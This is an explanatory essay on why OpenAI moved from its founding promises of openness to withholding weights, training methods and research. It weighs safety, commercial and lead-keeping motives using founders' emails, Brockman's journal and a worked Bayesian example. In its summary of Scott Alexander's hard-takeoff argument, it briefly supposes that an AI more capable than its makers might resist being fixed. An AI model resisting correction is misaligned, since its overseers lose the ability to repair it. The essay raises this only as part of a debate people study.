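# Safety and commercial motives behind OpenAI's turn to secrecy

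## What OpenAI shared, what it stopped sharing, and the rival explanations

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others founded it in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and promised to share its work. In March 2023 the company released GPT-4, then its leading language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next), but published almost nothing about how it had built the model.

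Observers disagree about why OpenAI became more secretive. Its leaders may have come to expect more dangerous AI and thought it reckless to share it openly. Or a for-profit arm created in 2019, a partnership with Microsoft and a growing number of competitors may have given them commercial interests to protect. They may also have wanted to stay ahead of rivals they trusted less than themselves. Judging these explanations requires knowing what OpenAI promised and what it later withheld.

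### The founding promises

OpenAI wrote in its founding announcement, *Introducing OpenAI* (2015), that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish what they did, in papers, blog posts or code, and that it would share any patents with the world.

The legal wording is weaker. Three days earlier, on 8 December 2015, the founders' lawyer had filed a certificate of incorporation in Delaware. A copy accompanies OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity registry. Under the certificate, the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Open-sourcing software means publishing its code under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. "Seek to" commits OpenAI only to trying, and the certificate does not define when openness is "applicable".

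OpenAI made its firmest commitment to openness in its 2016 application for tax exemption, which the Associated Press obtained and described in ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. OpenAI promised to make its research freely available to the public "on a nondiscriminatory basis" and to release software under open source licences. It said it had no plans to develop commercial products, but it intended to keep ownership of any intellectual property it created.

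Musk has said OpenAI was designed to be an open source company, while the business scholars Legenvre and Autio argue in *OpenAI* that the company's founders never meant it to be purely open source. The wording of the announcement and the certificate supports a strong default in favour of publishing, but not an unconditional duty to publish. Neither document mentions model weights, which later became the main subject of dispute.

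### Weights, and two ways of giving people a model

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model of 2020, has 175 billion of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model without asking its maker. In an open-weight release, the maker puts the weights up for download and cannot take them back afterward.

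The main alternative is access through an API, or application programming interface. The model's weights stay on the maker's servers, and a customer's software sends text to the model over the internet and gets text back. The maker can charge for this, watch how customers use the model, and cut them off. The same arrangement therefore suits a company worried about misuse and a company that wants revenue, which is a large part of why the motives are hard to separate.

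### Four kinds of secrecy

OpenAI restricted four things on different schedules, so there was no single moment when it "closed". These were its model weights, its training methods and data, its research results, and information about its own conduct.

Weights were the first thing OpenAI stopped sharing. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) introduced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights, and announced that OpenAI would release only a much smaller version because of concern about malicious use. Over the following months, OpenAI published successively larger versions while watching for misuse, a procedure it called staged release, and finally released the full weights. With GPT-3 it offered an API instead, and it did not release another open-weight language model until August 2025. It still released some other kinds of models openly. In a comment to a US government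 agency, OpenAI (2024) pointed to its open release of CLIP, which connects images with text, and Whisper, which transcribes speech.

In 2019 OpenAI withheld GPT-2's dataset and training code along with the weights, but it went on describing its methods and data in detail. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, lists the number of layers, batch size and learning rate for eight models. It gives the training mixture as 60% filtered web pages from an archive called Common Crawl, 22% pages linked on the forum Reddit, 8% from each of two collections of books, and 3% Wikipedia. It also reports that a bug let some test material into the training data and that retraining would have cost too much. The paper identifies the book collections only as "Books1" and "Books2", so a reader could not have rebuilt GPT-3 exactly, though a well-funded competitor could have made a good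 start.

Three years later, OpenAI had stopped sharing these details. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, hardware, computing power, dataset construction and training method. It describes GPT-4 only in general terms, as a Transformer (the standard design for language models) trained on public and licensed data and then adjusted using human feedback. OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons.

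**Research results** are findings, as distinct from the means of reproducing them. The GPT-4 report gives scores on dozens of exams, including a simulated bar exam on which the model placed in the top 10%. It also shows that OpenAI had predicted aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power or less, but it does not include enough detail for an outsider to repeat the prediction. OpenAI went further in this direction in 2026 with a mass release of mathematics by a model it had not made public, which Retraction Watch (2026) covered in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*.

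OpenAI came to publish a narrower range of results, though no specific date marks the change. This kind of secrecy is also the hardest to observe, because outsiders can't tell that a finding is missing if the company never publishes it.

In its 2017 registration form, OpenAI told California that it wanted "to openly share its plans and capabilities along the way". For *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) extracted the mission statement from each of OpenAI's federal tax returns. He found nearly the same sentence in the return for 2016 but not in the one for 2018. Returns come out well after the year they cover, and Fortune (2026) noted that the one for 2024 appeared in November 2025. OpenAI presumably finished the 2018 return in 2019 or later, so the deletion may have come before or after the creation of the for-profit arm. The deletion proves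 that OpenAI stopped making the promise in its tax returns, not that its behaviour changed. Some disclosure continued because charities must file public returns and because lawsuits later brought out private messages.

OpenAI can also share some of the four while withholding others. It published much of the recipe for GPT-3 but kept the weights. In *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), it did roughly the reverse, offering two language models for anyone to download and describing their architecture. United Nations University's *OpenAI's Strategic Shift* points out that the training code and datasets stayed private. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, read the release as a way of opening up while keeping the most valuable intellectual property hidden. Seven months before the release, Altman had conceded that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source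 and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had reduced its lead (Fortune, 2025).

### The company changed too

OpenAI's legal form changed over the same years. In the post *OpenAI LP*, OpenAI (2019) said that it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff, and that no existing structure let it raise the money while keeping its mission first. It therefore created a "capped-profit" company, a for-profit business controlled by the nonprofit's board, in which investors could earn only a fixed multiple of their stake. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. For the first investors the cap was 100 times their stake, so by TechCrunch's calculation, someone who put in $10 million would reach the limit only after that stake had returned $1 billion.

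Four months later, *Microsoft invests in and partners with OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2019) announced $1 billion from Microsoft and a plan to license some of OpenAI's technology to cover costs. OpenAI released its first commercial product the next year (*OpenAI API*, OpenAI, 2020). Soon afterwards, *OpenAI licenses GPT-3 technology to Microsoft* (OpenAI, 2020) reported that Microsoft could use GPT-3 in its own products. OpenAI has since replaced the capped-profit arrangement with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must advance a stated mission and consider interests beyond its shareholders'. The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

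The Charter sets out OpenAI's principles for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In it, OpenAI predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing".

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 and 11 December 2015 | Founders incorporate OpenAI as a nonprofit, then announce it |
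| April 2018 | OpenAI issues its Charter and predicts that it will publish less |
| 14 February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2 and withholds the full weights, dataset and training code |
| 11 March 2019 | OpenAI announces the capped-profit company |
| 22 July 2019 | Microsoft makes its first investment in OpenAI, $1 billion |
| 11 June 2020 | OpenAI offers GPT-3 models through an API |
| 22 September 2020 | OpenAI licenses GPT-3 to Microsoft |
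| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 and withholds its size, data and methods |
| 5 August 2025 | OpenAI releases the open-weight gpt-oss models |
| 28 October 2025 | OpenAI announces the public benefit corporation |

The Charter carries no date on OpenAI's site, but two sources together place it in April 2018. In its GPT-2 announcement of February 2019, the company dated it to "nearly a year ago", and Silicon Republic's *Microsoft invests $1bn in OpenAI to develop Azure technologies* (2019) gives the month as April. The claim that the 2020 licence was exclusive comes from Microsoft. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, used the word in his headline, and VentureBeat repeated it. OpenAI left the word out of its own announcement and assured existing API customers that nothing would change for them.

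The timing does not clearly favor any one explanation. OpenAI predicted in its Charter that it would publish less, eleven months before it created the capped-profit company and had outside investors to satisfy. But GPT-2 came only 25 days before that company, when OpenAI must already have been preparing the restructuring.

### Three explanations

The safety explanation is that OpenAI withholds things to prevent harm, either from people who misuse its models or from AI that its makers cannot control. OpenAI has given this explanation since its Charter. The argument depends on how powerful its leaders believed AI would become, and how soon. Publishing a weak model does little damage and benefits many people, but publishing a very powerful one is a serious risk because nobody can reverse the release. Sutskever, then chief scientist, rejected the earlier policy of openness on these grounds, telling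 an interviewer, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong" (quoted in Mollman, 2023, *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open*). In its 2024 comment, OpenAI also described working with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers who were using its models, and argued that this would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the weights on their own machines.

The commercial explanation is that OpenAI is secretive to protect its revenue, its investment or the company's value. Musk is the best-known proponent, but he is not neutral, since he left the board in 2018 and later founded a competing AI company. In February 2023 he complained that OpenAI had become "a closed source, maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft", as quoted by Mollman. Legenvre and Autio reach a similar but less accusatory conclusion. They argue that after 2017 progress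 came to depend on enormous computing power. Google and Meta could pay for it out of established businesses such as advertising, and use AI to strengthen those businesses. OpenAI had no other business, so it had to sell the models themselves, which is hard to do if anyone can download them. This account doesn't require anyone to have acted in bad faith. The commercial explanation also has a legal version, which applies mainly to training data. Mollman suggests that OpenAI may have kept quiet about GPT-4's sources because artists were already suing other developers over copyright.

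Under the lead-keeping explanation, which combines elements of both, OpenAI withholds information to stay ahead of rivals because it believes the world is safer if it reaches AGI first. The idea has roots in OpenAI's founding announcement of 2015, in which the company hoped to become "a leading research institution" that would put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. In its Charter, OpenAI insisted that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence over the result. Neither text recommends secrecy as a way to keep the lead, although a private email of early 2016 had already raised the idea of sharing less science. OpenAI also promised in the Charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first and to help it instead, which conflicts with the aim of staying ahead.

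This third possibility makes even OpenAI's frankest admissions harder to interpret. When Sutskever acknowledged in 2023 that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", many readers will have taken this as an admission about money, and he may have meant it that way. But "competitive" could also describe a company that hides its methods to protect a lead it sincerely thinks is good for the world.

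## What evidence could tell the motives apart

A reason counts as a motive for OpenAI's secrecy if OpenAI would have shared more without it. For example, if OpenAI would have published GPT-4's training methods without competitors, then competition was a motive. Lawyers call this a but-for test. When a school district fires a teacher who has both spoken out on public matters and made obscene gestures at students, courts ask whether the district would have fired the teacher anyway if the teacher hadn't spoken out.

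The test fails when each of two reasons is strong enough alone. In *The Jurisprudence of Mixed Motives*, the legal scholar Verstein (2018) imagines a manager who blocks an employee's promotion both because the employee is brusque and because she is a woman. The manager would have blocked it for either reason alone, so testing one reason at a time would suggest that neither mattered, which can't be right. Verstein calls such an act overdetermined.

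He gives each reason a strength and sets the combined strength needed to produce the act at 1. The numbers aren't measurements, but they help distinguish cases that are easy to confuse. Suppose the safety reason for withholding a model has a strength of 1.5 and the commercial reason 1.2. Either reason alone would lead OpenAI to withhold the model, so safety is the larger motive but not a decisive one. If safety instead has a strength of 0.9 and commerce 0.2, safety is by far the stronger reason, yet OpenAI would have released the model without the commercial one. A critic who says that money made a difference and a defender who says that safety was the main concern may therefore both be right.

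### Whose motive?

People in a company may also support the same decision for different reasons. A researcher might support withholding a model because criminals could misuse it, a sales manager because customers would otherwise get it free, and an executive because a rival would copy it. In *Why Did They Do That?*, a study of how scholars of international relations attribute reasons, O'Mahoney (2015) points out that a group can act on a justification its members accept even if it isn't what motivates them. Someone may even offer a reason that doesn't motivate him because he knows the others would reject his real one. If safety was the only reason everyone at OpenAI could accept, the decision might not have been made without it. Safety would then pass the but-for test even if it had motivated none of the people in charge.

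Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, discuss a similar problem in research on civil war, where scholars argue over whether greed or grievance causes rebellion. They object that "both matter" is too vague to test, because it doesn't explain how the two combine. In one of their more specific versions, greedy leaders exploit followers' real grievances and could not start a rebellion without them. The equivalent for OpenAI would be executives who want something exclusive to sell and staff who fear misuse. This version predicts different private messages from one in which everyone involved holds both motives.

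### One belief behind both motives

If OpenAI's leaders believe that AI becomes more capable when trained with more computing power, they will expect future models to be more dangerous and much more expensive to train. Donations probably can't cover that expense, so they need investors, who want something that competitors can't simply download. The same belief therefore leads to both a safety reason and a commercial reason for secrecy, so the two explanations partly share a cause.

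Other AI developers face cost pressure too. According to *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026), rising training costs favour developers with capital, and the choice between open and closed is often a "strategic calculation" that depends partly on the business model. But investors don't necessarily push a firm towards secrecy, and they might tolerate a good deal of publishing. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) explains that a firm can't easily profit from an idea that everyone may use, but he lists ways to do it. Copying takes time, so the originator gets a head start, and a software firm can give its product away and sell technical support.

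Because both motives share a cause, some evidence that seems to favour safety is weaker than it looks. If OpenAI's leaders became more alarmed about AI shortly before they became more secretive, the same change of mind would also have led them to seek money. Two imagined cases separate the motives better than imagining the leaders without the belief behind both. In the first, the leaders expect equally powerful AI, but a government covers all the costs and asks for nothing exclusive in return. If they would still have withheld the model, they didn't need a commercial motive. In the second, the models are just as expensive and profitable but harmless, and a decision to withhold them anyway would show that the leaders didn't need a safety motive.

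Money can also influence belief. A company that profits from secrecy has an incentive to find arguments about danger convincing, and its leaders may be sincere when they repeat them. Bostrom makes a related point about laboratories that keep outsiders away because the outsiders might care less about safety. He notes that most groups will probably consider themselves exceptionally altruistic whether or not they are, so this argument lends itself to rationalisation.

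### What a safety-minded laboratory would share

Even a laboratory that cared only about safety would have found it hard to choose between openness and secrecy. Krakovna (2016) reported in *Clopen AI* that AI safety researchers disagreed about openness, and many people feared that secrecy would concentrate power in a few hands. Musk had cited that fear as a reason for founding OpenAI.

Bostrom thought more openness would probably do good in the near term, since it spreads useful techniques at little cost. It also lets outsiders look for dangers, which he considered especially valuable because developers get regular feedback on a system's abilities and so can fool themselves more easily about its safety. His main worry was the last stage before AI that greatly exceeds human ability. If every laboratory has the same algorithms, no one has much of a lead. If a finished system then needed six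 more months of work to make it controllable, a developer with a year's lead could do the work and stay ahead, but one with a week's lead would lose first place to a less careful rival by doing it.

That is the best argument for lead-keeping, and it makes the commercial motive much harder to identify, because a lead that allows a pause also helps sell products. O'Mahoney describes a chain of reasons, each a means to the next. OpenAI might hide a training method to keep customers, keep customers to pay for computing power, buy computing power to reach AGI first, and want to reach it first so that it can make AGI safe. A message that mentions only customers is equally consistent with this whole chain and with a company that stopped caring about anything beyond the customers.

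Bostrom's case for secrecy applied mostly to science and source code, and mostly to the late stages of development. He called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good" as long as it does not reveal too much else, and he generally welcomed openness about an organisation's goals and governance. He was more ambivalent about disclosing a system's capabilities, which helps society prepare but may intensify the race. He suggested that a project could start open and close at the right moment, though a promise of openness that the project can withdraw is not a firm commitment to share the benefits. OpenAI's change of policy is therefore not in itself evidence of bad faith. Its early openness isn't proof of altruism either, since Bostrom noted that researchers like to publish and that openness helps a laboratory recruit them.

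A second argument for secrecy concerns misuse. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) warned that publishing every new capability by default would give better tools to criminals and hostile states. Three of its 26 authors worked at OpenAI. The report asked whether researchers should delay or withhold some findings, as computer security researchers do when they give a software maker time to fix a flaw. It also observed that AI researchers who withheld results at the time usually did so to protect intellectual property, for example to avoid being "scooped". This suggests that secrecy was normally commercial or professional before OpenAI said anything about dangerous models.

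Brundage and colleagues warned that concerns about misuse should not serve as an excuse for extra secrecy when the real motive is corporate competitiveness. They wrote that anyone adopting new restrictions should explain them publicly so that others can evaluate the reasons. They also wanted researchers to study options such as sharing sensitive results with vetted organisations and "central access" licensing, the kind of arrangement OpenAI later chose for its API. They took the licensing idea from services that companies were already selling.

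Computer security also offers a reason to doubt that secrecy protects anyone. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) explains that security researchers consider it unwise to rely on hiding a system's design, because attackers can find the flaws anyway while outsiders can't help fix them. The paper concedes that hiding a design makes attacks harder. Its argument is also weaker for model weights, because the fear there is that attackers will use the model, not break it. The argument applies better to data and training methods, which AI companies generally prefer to hide.

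### Where the motives predict different behaviour

Discriminating evidence is evidence much more likely under one motive than under another. The table gives six places to look for it.

| | Safety motive | Commercial motive | Lead-keeping motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | OpenAI withholds more after results reveal a dangerous ability | It withholds more around investments, licences and product launches | It withholds more as rivals catch up or AGI seems near |
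| **Items withheld** | Whatever helps people cause harm; safety findings stay public | Whatever competitors could copy, however harmless | Whatever speeds up rival research |
| **From whom** | Likely misusers; vetted researchers get access | Competitors and people who don't pay; partners get access | Other leading laboratories, except any it trusts to go first |
| **A rival releases a similar model** | OpenAI has less reason to withhold its own, since the harm is already possible | It releases more if openness now wins users | It guards its next advance more closely |
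| **Cost** | It gives up revenue or delays a product | It gives up revenue only for a larger return later | It gives up revenue but not its lead |
| **Reversal** | It shares again when tests or defences lower the risk | It shares again when sharing pays | It shares again when the lead is safe or already lost |

Timing can rule out an explanation more easily than it can prove one. BetterEvaluation, a website about evaluation methods, uses timing as an example of a "hoop test", which an explanation must pass to remain plausible, though passing doesn't prove the explanation. A cause has to come before its effect, but executives negotiate deals for months before signing them, and researchers see results long before publishing them. Secrecy that begins a few weeks before an investment may therefore still be due to it.

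A company's response to a rival's release is often a poor test of its motives, because a safety-minded company and a profit-seeking one might both respond by opening up. Its willingness to give up profit is more useful evidence. The commercial motive doesn't readily explain why a company would delay a profitable product over a danger its customers haven't noticed, though a small, well-publicised sacrifice could simply be good marketing. Secrecy about how a laboratory governs itself may also be revealing, because neither Bostrom's argument about races nor the argument about misuse is much of a reason for it.

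### A worked example

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, show how to weigh evidence about a single historical case using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. For two rival explanations, it comes to this:

*odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the motive was safety ÷ chance of the evidence if the motive was commercial)*

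The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one motive divided by its probability under the other. The numbers here are invented to show how the method works. Start with even odds between a purely safety motive and a purely commercial one, and suppose OpenAI issues a statement giving both safety and competition as reasons for withholding a model. The evidence is that OpenAI made this statement, whether or not it is true. A safety-minded company might well say it, and so might a commercial one that wanted to look responsible. If the probability of the statement is 60% under the safety motive and 50% under the commercial one, the likelihood ratio is 1.2, and the probability of the safety motive rises from 50% to about 55%.

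Repeating the statement adds very little, because after the first one we would expect the others under either explanation. Treating five similar statements as separate pieces of evidence would give odds of about 2.5 to 1 (1.2 to the fifth power). Fairfield and Charman stress that each new piece of evidence must be judged in light of those already counted.

Suppose we find a private message in which an executive proposes releasing a model to hurt a rival. A company that based its release decisions on danger would rarely produce such a message, so we might assign it a 1% chance under the safety motive and 10% under the commercial one. If the two motives started at even odds, the message would move them to 10 to 1 in favour of the commercial motive, or about 91%. The message concerns a release, so it bears on secrecy only if the same thinking governed what OpenAI withheld. Fairfield and Charman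 would reserve "decisive" for a likelihood ratio of around 1,000, so a ratio of 10 is well short of proof. The message also wouldn't help distinguish the commercial motive from the motive of keeping a lead, because it is about equally likely under both.

The result depends heavily on the 1%. O'Mahoney argues that people adjust the reasons they give to suit private audiences as well as public ones. An official writing to colleagues may hide idealistic motives to seem hard-headed. If safety-minded executives sometimes do the same, the 1% might be 5%, and the probability of a commercial motive would rise only to 67%. O'Mahoney recommends preferring the explanation that fits the statements, actions and circumstances taken together.

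OpenAI probably had more than one motive, but the example so far has allowed for only one. Fairfield and Charman treat mixtures as separate hypotheses. Applied here, their approach gives five: the motive was entirely safety, mostly safety, an even mix, mostly commercial or entirely commercial. In this example, each hypothesis has a starting probability of 20%, and the chance of the message rises in equal steps from 1% if the motive was entirely safety to 10% if it was entirely commercial.

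| Commercial share of the motive | Chance of the message | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 20% | 4% |
| 25% | 3.25% | 20% | 12% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 20% | 20% |
| 75% | 7.75% | 20% | 28% |
| 100% | 10% | 20% | 36% |

The message that raised the probability of a purely commercial motive from 50% to 91% now raises it from 20% to 36%. The average commercial share rises from 50% to about 70%. A pure safety motive becomes very unlikely, but the message barely distinguishes a company that cared only about money from one that also cared somewhat about safety. A 70% share also wouldn't settle whether OpenAI would have released the model without a commercial motive, because concern about safety might have been enough to keep it private.

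## Private emails and notes from before the 2019 restructuring

On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's founding announcement, Demis Hassabis emailed Elon Musk to criticise his plans for AI. Hassabis ran DeepMind, the Google laboratory that OpenAI's founders saw as their main rival. He had seen Musk and his colleagues praising open source AI in interviews, and he warned that their approach was "actually very dangerous". He referred Musk to *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay by Scott Alexander on the blog Slate Star Codex, for some of the reasons.

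Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, and Sutskever replied within an hour. He wrote that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He took the "Open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and he thought it "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later.

The exchange became public because Musk later sued OpenAI. In March 2024, OpenAI (2024) published Sutskever's reply to argue that Musk had never expected it to open-source AGI. Early copies of the thread left out Hassabis's name, but Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) included his name and full message.

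Sutskever made the safety argument in January 2016, when OpenAI had no product, no investors and no language model worth withholding, so its leaders can't have invented it years later to excuse what they did with GPT-2 or GPT-4. It is less clear whether he was being completely candid, because he was writing to the laboratory's main donor, who had called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" and had just passed on a warning about safety.

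### Alexander's argument

OpenAI's founders had defended openness as a protection against concentrated power. Altman told the journalist Steven Levy in December 2015 that many AIs in many hands would stop the occasional bad actor. He also promised that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone".

Alexander agreed that this made sense if AI improved slowly and its owners could control it. He was worried about what would happen otherwise, and his argument goes roughly as follows:

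1. Some developers will test a powerful AI for as long as it takes to be confident that it is safe. Others will want to finish first.
2. Testing takes time, so a careless developer who starts with the same knowledge will finish sooner.
3. The careful developers can win only if they have an advantage, such as employing the best researchers.
4. If they publish their work, they lose that advantage. The careless developer downloads it, skips the testing and switches the system on.
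5. If the system then improves very quickly, nobody has time to correct the mistake, and there are no comparable AIs to keep it in check.

The last step depends on what Alexander called a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly the intelligence of a cow to far beyond any human in perhaps a month. He argued that this was plausible because getting from cows to hominids with spears took about twenty million years, while getting from there to nuclear weapons took only tens of thousands. He suggested that once researchers understood the basic principles, they might build AI that matched and then passed human intelligence just by simulating more neurons.

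He also doubted that anyone could control the result. Even after years of testing, Google Maps occasionally directs drivers off a cliff. Google can fix those errors, but a system more capable than its makers might resist being fixed, and tests on a much weaker version might not reveal the problem.

Alexander thought a monopoly on AI was a much smaller danger. He noted that people had once been terrified of Microsoft's dominance, and then Apple and Google outcompeted it. A government could also break up or regulate a company that became too powerful.

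In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2016) disputed the idea of a fast takeoff, arguing that the first human-level AI would require large-scale computing resources. If so, far fewer careless people could use a published design.

### What Sutskever accepted

Sutskever restated the argument with two conditions. If a hard takeoff occurs, and if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then open-sourcing everything helps someone unscrupulous to build the unsafe kind. He didn't say how likely he thought either condition was. But his conclusion that OpenAI should become less open later was unconditional, so he presumably took both seriously enough to plan for them. He did not accept the implication of Alexander's reasoning that OpenAI should stop sharing straight away.

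Alexander feared the most careless developer in the world, but Sutskever feared someone unscrupulous "with access to overwhelming amount of hardware". Hibbard's objection doesn't apply to this version of the argument, because someone with that much hardware could run the design. But in 2016 the organisations with the most hardware included Google, OpenAI's chief competitor. A laboratory that followed Sutskever's safety argument would hide its research from much the same people as one that only wanted to keep a lead, so the email is little help in telling the two motives apart.

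OpenAI could close gradually only if it could tell that dangerous AI was getting near, and a hard takeoff would give little warning. If Alexander was right that a few basic principles would be enough, OpenAI might have published them before it thought there was anything to hide. Sutskever named no date, capability or test by which the founders would know they were "closer", so someone who later wanted to stop publishing for commercial reasons could have cited his email at almost any time.

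Altman received a copy of the exchange, and the published thread contains no objection from him. He had told Musk in June 2015 that the founders would have "an ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source. In November 2015 he proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", according to an email published in December 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). So he had planned for safety-based limits before OpenAI existed, which supports the company's account. But his promise to Levy was more absolute than what he had told Musk.

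### Openness as a way to recruit

Sutskever ended his email by adding in brackets that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term" for recruitment purposes. In the main text of its March 2024 post, OpenAI ended the quotation just before this remark, though Willison (2024) quoted it in full the next day. The shortened quotation makes OpenAI's early openness look like a principle that only danger could override, whereas Sutskever had given a practical reason for it.

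Other messages support him. On 8 December 2015, while the founders were drafting their announcement, Musk told Altman that its whole point was to attract top talent. In February 2016 Brockman described OpenAI's standard offer as $175,000 in salary plus a $125,000 bonus, and mentioned a candidate earning $800,000 a year at Facebook. Freedom to publish would have helped make up for the lower pay.

If OpenAI shared its work partly to attract employees, it had less reason to share once it could attract them in other ways. The capped-profit company let it offer them something like the shares they would get at a startup. On this account, OpenAI might have become more secretive after 2019 even if its leaders had not become more worried about safety or more interested in money.

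A remark in brackets doesn't establish that recruitment was the only reason, though. In March 2016 Brockman sent Musk proposed answers for a fact-checker at *Wired*. He wanted to say that giving away research was best for the world in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. Musk approved. The founders were evidently willing to tell the public about the planned change, though Brockman's proposed answer didn't mention hiring.

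### Computing costs and the for-profit talks

When Musk asked about progress in February 2016, Sutskever told him that OpenAI couldn't build AI because it lacked key ideas, and that large computer clusters mattered less. By June 2017 he had changed his mind. In an email OpenAI published, he attributed "95% of progress" to the ability to run big experiments quickly, and said the smallest cluster that could keep a laboratory competitive was now 10 to 100 times larger than before.

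In July he asked to expand from 600 GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, to 5,000. He estimated that Google Brain, another Google laboratory, had about 100,000. The expansion would cost up to $12 million for equipment and $5–6 million to run for a year. He believed the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion in total.

In the same email, he forecast that in as little as four years a single overnight experiment might use enough computing power for "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", provided someone had found the right algorithm. He expected finding it to take another two to four years. He also wanted OpenAI to secure "an overwhelming hardware advantage", and hoped that exclusive access to chips from the startup Cerebras would put it far ahead.

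A single belief about computing power led Sutskever to predict that AGI was imminent, to conclude that OpenAI needed capital, and to want a lead. Any alarm among OpenAI's leaders in 2017 therefore can't count as evidence for the safety motive alone.

OpenAI has since said that its leaders realised in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year, but their estimates for the near future were much lower. In November Brockman put the most they would need for 2018 at $150 million, and noted that more money wouldn't make them work any faster at that point. The two accounts are compatible, because Sutskever expected costs to grow exponentially. But the founders turned to investors in 2017 more because of the costs they forecast than because they couldn't pay their bills.

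Musk agreed that OpenAI might need to change. On 13 July Brockman reported Musk's view that a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be any longer, and said that he and Sutskever agreed. A week later Musk sent them an article about China's AI plans with the comment, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," and called this another possible reason to change course. Brockman replied with a plan for OpenAI to add a for-profit business in 2018 and eventually become a government project. Musk was worried about theft, which is a reason for secrecy even if the thief only wants to use the technology commercially.

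The talks broke down in September over Musk's demands for majority ownership, initial control and the chief executive role. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They feared that Musk could end up with absolute control over AGI. They asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation, because his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing. They also criticised themselves for letting "the idea of financial return" in two or three years drive their decisions.

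That last admission is credible because it made them look worse to the people they were negotiating with. But it concerns equity and control, and the published messages about the for-profit contain very little about whether it would share its research. The messages are evidence that two people who feared an AGI dictatorship were also tempted by money, which makes it harder to describe OpenAI's leaders as motivated only by safety or only by money.

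### Brockman's notes

Brockman also kept a private journal, which Musk's lawyers obtained for the lawsuit. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes a September 2017 entry in which he wrote, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon," and then, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both the founders' ability to choose and "the economics". *OpenAI cofounder's notes seemingly point to plan with Altman to oust Musk* (Tom's Hardware) quotes a longer version, in which he asks whether Musk is the "glorious leader" he would pick.

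The entry's exact date is unclear, but it may be the one weighing money against the mission that the Wall Street Journal's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud* dates to August. The newspaper describes Brockman's writing as a stream of consciousness, full of self-doubt, and asking himself a question doesn't show that he had made a decision. Still, he had no donor or colleague to impress. Many commercial aims could be steps towards safer AI, but a personal fortune of $1 billion is hard to explain that way. The entry is the clearest evidence from these years that private gain mattered to one of the founders.

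OpenAI accused Musk of cherry-picking and published longer passages in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). Some of the added context helps the company. Musk's lawyers had quoted Brockman's note that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because it would be a lie if OpenAI became a for-profit three months later. In the longer passage, he then drafts what he could honestly say instead, that the founders had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went. On that point, he seems to have been trying to avoid a false promise.

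Other lines look no better in context. Brockman expected Musk to "correctly" say that the founders hadn't been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit without him. Tom's Hardware observed that OpenAI's reply also left out the $1 billion entry. Each side has chosen excerpts that suit it, so the absence of a motive from either selection is only weak evidence against that motive.

According to OpenAI's own post, Brockman ranked the options in November 2017. He put a public benefit corporation with a suitable control structure first, a nonprofit "w/ lots of funding" second, and quitting to start something new third. He préferred the corporation even to a well-funded nonprofit, although OpenAI says that its leaders wanted a for-profit because a nonprofit couldn't raise enough capital. He may have doubted that the donations would last, wanted shares to attract staff, or wanted shares himself.

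Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition* (2026) reports that when Musk's lawyers later questioned Brockman under oath, he said becoming a billionaire was a secondary motivation but that "it definitely mattered". At the trial, when his stake was worth about $30 billion, he testified that compensation was "certainly secondary to the mission", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He had every reason to play down the money, so his admission that it mattered is more credible than his claim that it came second, and even a secondary motive could have been decisive.

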